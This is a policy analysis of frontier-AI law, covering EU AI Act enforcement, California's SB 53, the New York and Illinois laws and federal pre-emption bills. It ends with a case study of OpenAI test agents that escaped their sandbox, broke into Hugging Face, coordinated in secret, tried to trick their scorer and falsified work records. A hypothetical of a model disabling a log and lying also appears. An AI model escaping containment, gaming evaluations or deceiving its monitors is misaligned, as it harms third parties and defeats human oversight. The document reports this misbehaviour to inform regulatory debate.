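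The maximum fine is less than half that for a prohibited practice. A company could therefore pay more for unfairly scoring people's social behavior than for failing to reduce the risk of a biological attack. For the largest developers, the power to keep a model off the EU market may be a greater threat than the fine, because they would lose sales for as long as the ban lasted.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model require access to its source code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) and the computers that run it. They can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off its logs so that it cannot watch the evaluation. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer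 in the previous 12 months.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings, if the evidence points to an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. None of the instruments in New York or Colorado includes a comparable power.

The digital omnibus also gave the AI Office the right to enter company premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. This right covers AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but the Act has no equivalent for the models themselves. Most frontier developers also do their main research in the United States. The Office therefore depends largely on developers to provide evidence about training.

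The European Commission intends to start with technical discussions with developers and can use its formal powers if discussions are not sufficient, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Officials can learn a lot from these discussions because engineers may speak more freely before lawyers become involved. However, the public cannot see whether a discussion led a company to fix anything.

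### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model developers in the EU. He infers from the requests that the Office expects companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk, prepared the required documents, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

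The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. For AI systems, the digital omnibus uses "simple request" to mean one that a company may decline to answer. Under the rules for models, however, a company can be fined just for refusing a request, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

By November, the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions directly concern loss of control and require companies to account for changes in their safety practices. The answers would reduce the risk only if the Office could check them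 and act on what it found.

Several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a similar point in an open letter that month. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

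### Staff and expertise

Just before enforcement began, the Commission announced a new team of 38 people, as McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit alone, and 200 for the Act as a whole. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

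The Office's workload depends on how many developers the rules cover. Signatories normally have to update the Model Reports for their most capable models every six months. If ten developers each had one such model, the Office would receive about 20 reports a year. Each would cover at least the four specified risks, which makes about 80 risk assessments to review, before counting new models and incidents. Repeating the tests behind just one assessment could take several specialists a month. A team of 38 could read all the reports and investigate a few in depth, but not check every result.

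The Office may find it harder to recruit the right people than to pay for them. The drafting experts praised its technical staff but said there were too few of them and that urgent deadlines took up their time. Nobody was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. The experts advised the Commission to recruit faster, approach candidates directly and pay more, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does.

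Since then, the Office has gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, works on the safety and verification of AI systems. The Office has also opened a secure channel for employees to report violations. Officials could learn more about an unreleased model from one well-informed employee than from many written requests, especially since the Office cannot inspect a laboratory in California.

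The digital omnibus says that the Commission should give the Office enough staff and money, including enough permanent specialists. This statement is in the preamble and does not change the EU's budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any posts.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a probability of a mass-casualty attack above which a developer must hold back a model. Each developer sets its own limits. For each specified risk, it must define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer can meet the last requirement by adding a level so high that no model will reach it soon.

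Suppose one company decides to add safeguards once a model can help a novice with any difficult step in making a biological weapon. A second company decides to add them only once a model can guide a novice through the whole process. Both limits are measurable and based on capabilities. If the two companies develop equally dangerous models that can explain several difficult steps but not all of them, the first company must add safeguards and the second can release its model without adding any.

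Defenders of the Act reply that the AI Office can reject the second company's limit, and they have a sound legal basis. The company must justify why its limits keep the risk acceptable, and following the Code does not create a presumption that it has complied with the Act. Article 55 separately requires it to reduce systemic risks. The Office also receives every signatory's full framework, so it can ask the second company why it tolerates a risk that its competitor does not.

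Comparing companies works less well if they all relax their limits together. The Code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what developers of these models accept, so best practice would decline if they all accepted more risk. The state of the art also includes research and governance, so the Office could point to independent work that supports a stricter limit. But it would need enough expertise of its own to defend that limit against a company that knows the model far better.

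A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it, and it can challenge the decision in court. The law sets no numerical limit, so the case would depend on expert judgment. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but scientists cannot yet measure the probability of such an attack well enough to say which models exceed the limit. Letting developers make the first proposal is therefore defensible, provided that someone with access to the evidence reviews the proposal in time.

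The timetable gives officials little time to review a model before release. A developer has to finalize a new framework at least two weeks before release and give it to the AI Office within five business days, which can leave officials about one week to read it. The Model Report is due by the day of release, and the Office can allow up to 15 more business days for the full version. After release, the Commission can still have a model withdrawn quickly if it runs on the developer's own servers. But if the developer has published the weights, everyone who downloaded them will still have copies. To prevent that, officials would have to request the test results themselves and object before release.

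## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure law aimed at catastrophic risk. Like the EU's rules for models, it applies to companies that train frontier models, regardless of how their customers use them. But it gives officials no power to evaluate a model or take it off the market. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and lets the state sue those that don't follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

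SB 53 is a smaller successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they wrote in response, recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. SB 53 narrowed further as it went through the Legislature. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), early drafts let the state's attorney general update the definitions by regulation. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the Legislature for changing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed the same shift from liability to transparency in bills in New York and Michigan.

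### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training. A company might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then use another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, so the law would cover the model even though neither stage alone reached the threshold. The computing power a model uses to answer questions doesn't count.

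A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Every frontier developer has some duties, but most of the important ones apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could therefore train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could cover such a company. The Legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then have to pass another law.

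### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
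- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The threshold of 50 people is far lower than the million deaths in Saeri and colleagues' survey, so the law also covers disasters on the scale of a large terrorist attack. However, the list of routes leaves out some very serious events. If criminals used a model to attack a payment network and directed it at every step, the attack would not meet the second condition even if it caused $2 billion in damage. A stock market crash would not count either, because the law excludes losses in share value.

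Another exception covers information that anyone could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. A chatbot that repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook does not create a catastrophic risk under the law. The developer of the virus model could argue that this exception applies because every step appears somewhere in the scientific literature. The state could reply that the model mainly contributes expert guidance on combining the steps and correcting mistakes, which a novice could not find in any paper.

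Most deployment harms fall outside the definition. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations and all of them died, no single incident would have killed more than 50. Bad advice is also not on the list unless it concerns a weapon. Biased hiring decisions are not on the list either, however many applicants a program rejects.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

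Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
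4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last kind can warn officials before anyone is hurt. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help a novice make a virus, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was injured. It would have five days to report it under the EU's Code of Practice. The emphasis on injury also helps explain why SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers this omission a mistake.

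Whether a developer reports deception by its model depends heavily on the developer's own judgment. For example, a model working on a company's own code might switch off a log and then tell an engineer that the log is still running. The company could treat this as an ordinary software error or as a sign that the model would hide something worse. It has to report the event only if it concludes that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and outsiders would rarely know enough to disagree.

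### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

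When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report contains little more than a product description, including the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

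Neither document may contain a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The same rule covers anything else a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company could therefore break the law by telling journalists it had tested a model for biological risks when it had not, even if its published reports were accurate.

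The law also covers models that a developer has not released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer's framework must describe how it manages this risk, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The EU, by contrast, requires the full Model Report only when a model goes on the market. Under SB 53, however, the developer decides how often and how thoroughly to assess its internal models, and the state receives only the summary.

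The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Whether they do depends largely on how the Office uses them. Officials would learn little from a single summary saying that a model could not escape the company's controls. If they compared four in a row, they might see that the company kept raising its estimate of the model's abilities without strengthening its controls, and they could ask why.

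Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office is only required to review the developers' reports.

All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office will publish annual summaries that combine the incidents and omit the companies' names, so the public gets no official count of incidents during SB 53's first year. Secrecy can protect people if a report describes a weakness that others could exploit, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether developers report everything they should.

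### Promises without a safety level

SB 53 makes a developer's framework legally binding but does not set a minimum level of safety for its models. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested its safeguards. Another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" before releasing such a model. If both release one without outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not, even though their models are equally dangerous.

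This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Companies can also weaken a specific promise if they publish and explain the change. The temptation is smaller for companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, because the Code requires measurable limits. SB 53 alone gives California no grounds to reject a weakened framework.

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework, and making a false statement. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is hundreds of times higher. The California penalty is therefore unlikely to deter a large developer by itself, though a court's finding that the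 company broke its safety promises could drive away customers and strengthen other lawsuits against it.

### Who can blow the whistle

Employees are among the few people who can see whether a company follows its framework. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee monthly on the report they made, and inform senior management of reports at least quarterly.

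These protections are strong in court. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the company cannot suspend the judge's order by appealing.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who maintains the computers for a training run might be the first to notice a model copying files it should not touch, but she is not covered if safety is not part of her job.

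The engineer would still have the protection that California gives all employees who report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53. But SB 53 sets no required level of safety, so a model could be very dangerous without violating the law. The engineer might therefore first have to find that the company had broken a commitment in its framework, whereas a safety evaluator could report the danger itself.

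### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same training-compute threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Its main advantage is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Large developers must also register with New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), which opened its registration website on November 10, 2026. As in California, the public cannot request the incident reports.

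New York's shorter deadline helps only with events that meet the definition. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights on March 1, the developer notices the next day, and an attack using the model injures someone on June 1. If the developer learned of the injury immediately, it would have until June 4 to report it in New York and until June 16 in California. In both states, officials might not learn of the theft for three months, although a prompt report could have given hospitals and power companies time to prepare.

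Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither of the other two states has this requirement. The Act's penalties for repeated violations are higher than California's, and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

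| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for some duties; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Registration or similar filing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

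The audits are the most important difference, but they will not start until 2028. The Daily Herald reports that legislators amended the bill after objections from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Anthropic. The legislators clarified who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets, and they postponed the start by a year. They also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and added fees on large developers to pay for administering the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists whistleblower protection and a statement that developers file with the state as the duties that begin in 2027.

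An Illinois auditor will check whether a company complied with the law, which mostly means checking whether it followed its own framework. An audit could therefore find that a company complied even if its framework was weak. But it could also reveal that a company skipped a promised test or gave staff access to a model before completing a review.

Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. The three existing laws may already be enough to set the rules for the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, since writing a separate framework for each state makes little sense. If so, users in every state would benefit from the Illinois audits, though only the Illinois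 attorney general could sue a company that skipped one.

### The accusation against OpenAI

SB 53 faced its first prominent test in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. The company promised to assess each new model for risks from cyberattacks, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

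OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no risk tiers for any of them, though it assessed them under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber capabilities. But the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about after its agents escaped from a test in July.

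OpenAI replied that it is "confident" it complies with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said the newer framework explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. This could be a defense if the newer framework only restates existing assessments. It is a weaker defense for loss of control if the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk.

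OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize in each transparency report the assessments they made under their frameworks, along with the results, so in that case OpenAI may have left out a required summary. If it did not assess the models for loss of control at all, it may have broken its own promise. A court would have to decide whether either omission violated the law, and the penalties for three violations would total at most $3 million.

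Disclosure allowed The Midas Project to make its case without access to OpenAI's computers or internal documents, by comparing the company's published promises with its published reports. Before 2026, a missing risk tier would have broken only a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's four categories are the same four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess, so a detailed promise that satisfies EU officials can become enforceable in California. But the comparison would not have worked if OpenAI had promised less, and it doesn't show whether the models' safeguards were good enough.

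### Trust and verification

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026) is the most detailed study of the law's implementation. It presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because companies' disclosures can inform later policies. Companies know the technology best, so the law relies on them to design and explain their own safeguards. Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

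California still has many choices to make about how to carry this out, including how much detail to expect in a framework, which companies the law should cover and which incident reports to prioritize. Ziosi recommends that the state also develop a stronger group of independent evaluators, make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The study was written by people who know the subject unusually well, but several people who worked on it have since joined organizations with an interest in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

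Critics doubt that the law provides for much verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services can read what developers send, but SB 53 does not let it inspect a model, repeat a test or demand the data behind a summary. The attorney general could obtain internal documents after filing a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to file one. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

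The best argument for SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write a much more detailed law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law from early 2024 that specified which tests to run might have focused on chatbots' answers, and could easily have missed the danger from agents that work for hours, use tools and communicate with one another. Under SB 53, a developer can add a test for a new danger without waiting for legislators.

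Transparency also makes later rules easier to write. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the hope that disclosure will provide the information needed for future policies. After several years of reports, officials could see which safeguards most developers consider practical and require them of all developers. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, though not to stop there. It also supports requiring reports of near misses.

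### Congress and the White House try to replace state laws

Under pre-emption, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can set either a minimum that states may exceed or a single national rule that they may not add to. A national rule copied from SB 53 would extend California's catastrophic-risk duties across the country, but if it also prohibited stricter state laws, it would prevent the audits in Illinois from starting.

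The first major federal attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) advises companies that some of them may be challenged.

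Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting rules if the federal document is meant to address catastrophic risk and is about as strict as the state rules or stricter. A developer that chose this option could report only to federal officials. Failing to follow the federal document would then violate California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in California. The option does not cover safety frameworks or transparency reports.

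The Trump administration has begun creating a federal reporting system. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website during testing, because the practice version had failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. SB 53 probably would not have required a report about the visa applications, because they apparently injured nobody.

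Several proposals in Congress combine safety duties with pre-emption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would suspend certain state laws for three years. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

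That wording would most clearly apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which regulate companies because they develop certain models. New York City's hiring law would probably survive because it regulates employers that use software. For three years, states could keep most of their protections against everyday harms, but protection against catastrophic risk would depend on how well the federal government enforced its replacement.

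OpenAI made a similar proposal two days before the draft appeared. Its "reverse federalism" plan would turn the main features of the three state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Developers would have a single set of rules, and the public would get a national regulator with more technical expertise than most states can afford. But states would lose the ability to respond when the federal rules fell behind, as Illinois did when it added audits to California's model.

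In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting, risk assessments and independent audits, with stricter duties for larger developers. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a separate bill that would require companies to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that this bill would also override state AI laws. In September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run safety tests.

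By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

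## How the laws responded when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools.) Nobody was physically injured, but the event combined a loss of control, a cyberattack and the internal use of an unreleased model. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both address these dangers and were already in force, but neither clearly required OpenAI to report the incident.

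### The intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release, and the research model did most of the damage. The agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service between July 11 and July 13. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

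The agents took login credentials, private data and four private collections of code. The data included five customer datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). On July 16, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI system and had informed law enforcement. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its site and did not know whose system was responsible.

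OpenAI did not know either. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about other suspicious activity led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on July 20 they traced the attack to the company's own agents. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

The company had missed several warnings. In May, agents began leaving one another messages in an internal software store, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around then. On June 27, staff looked into another alert and advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

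OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to early accounts, they were trying to steal the answers to the test, but they had already worked out how to produce those.

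The agents expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify cheats, so they also tried to falsify those records. They succeeded in about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check.

### SB 53's definition, part by part

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The first part covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, but only if someone is hurt or killed. The agents took data, code and credentials from Hugging Face but injured nobody.

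The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The agents did two things that the law lists as routes to catastrophe: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm at Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

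The third is loss of control, which is the most natural description of what happened. For a week after the attack, OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents had carried it out. But the definition covers only "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", which excludes this incident. Without the injury requirement, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by August 4, 15 days after it discovered its agents' role.

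Those words were probably added late, as a concession. A 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly lists an amendment to the bill that limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, requires no injury, but the deception must serve to get around controls or monitoring, happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) found all of these conditions uncertain.

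At that time, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later described falsified records, which make deception much easier to establish. OpenAI could still argue that the agents meant to fool a test's scorer and not the company's safety monitoring, but the difference is small because people investigating an agent's conduct rely on the same records.

The condition about evaluations is probably met, because SB 53 excludes only an evaluation designed to bring out the deception itself, and ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack an assigned target. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports instead that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

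The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider an incident with small losses and no injuries far from mass casualties. An official could reply that hundreds of agents had just shown they could cooperate, falsify records and break into a company, which makes a billion-dollar cyberattack more plausible. The law does not specify how large an increase must be to count as material, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the report to find out whether the risk has increased.

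### California's response

The state interpreted SB 53 narrowly. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR published its findings about the falsified records 16 days later. The Office also told the news site that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That position is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, in which the AI company is the victim, but an AI company's own models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

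State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September, he said that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it had several triggers for reporting, and that vetoing it had been a mistake. SB 1047 would also have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut models down.

Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the Department of Technology's annual recommendations for updates cover only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Legislators would have to amend the definition of a critical safety incident on their own initiative.

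OpenAI once opposed California's SB 53 but now wants a stronger version of it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws have the same problem. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would define these incidents in four ways, three of which require no harm, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

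With a broader definition, officials would learn of more incidents but wouldn't get much detail about them. SB 53 requires a report to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have complied without mentioning the June 27 alert. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend giving agencies the power to investigate and to specify what reports must contain. They would also require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if no one could prove deception or loss of control.

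SB 53 might also have given the state some information. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel for developers to submit summaries of risks from internal use, and OpenAI may have discussed its escaped agents in one of those summaries.

California gained stronger powers by opening an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta began it in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details about its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued the company on November 16 (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

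### What the EU asked for and received

The break-in happened about three weeks before the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2. Officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That day, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, Fortune (2026) reported.

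In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report about a different event, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and filled it with their own messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required the report. Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The takeover of a disused website does not obviously fit any of these.

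OpenAI still had reasons to file a report. Under the Code of Practice, which it signed in 2025, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a very narrow reading of the rules would have looked bad after the summer's events. The Commission has not said when the report arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed promptly, although Reuters reported that its leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

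The break-in at Hugging Face would be a stronger case for mandatory reporting. Under the Code, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. If that deadline applied, OpenAI would have had to send a first report by July 25.

The AI Office then made formal requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Office asked, among other things, whether developers test models in environments the models cannot break out of.

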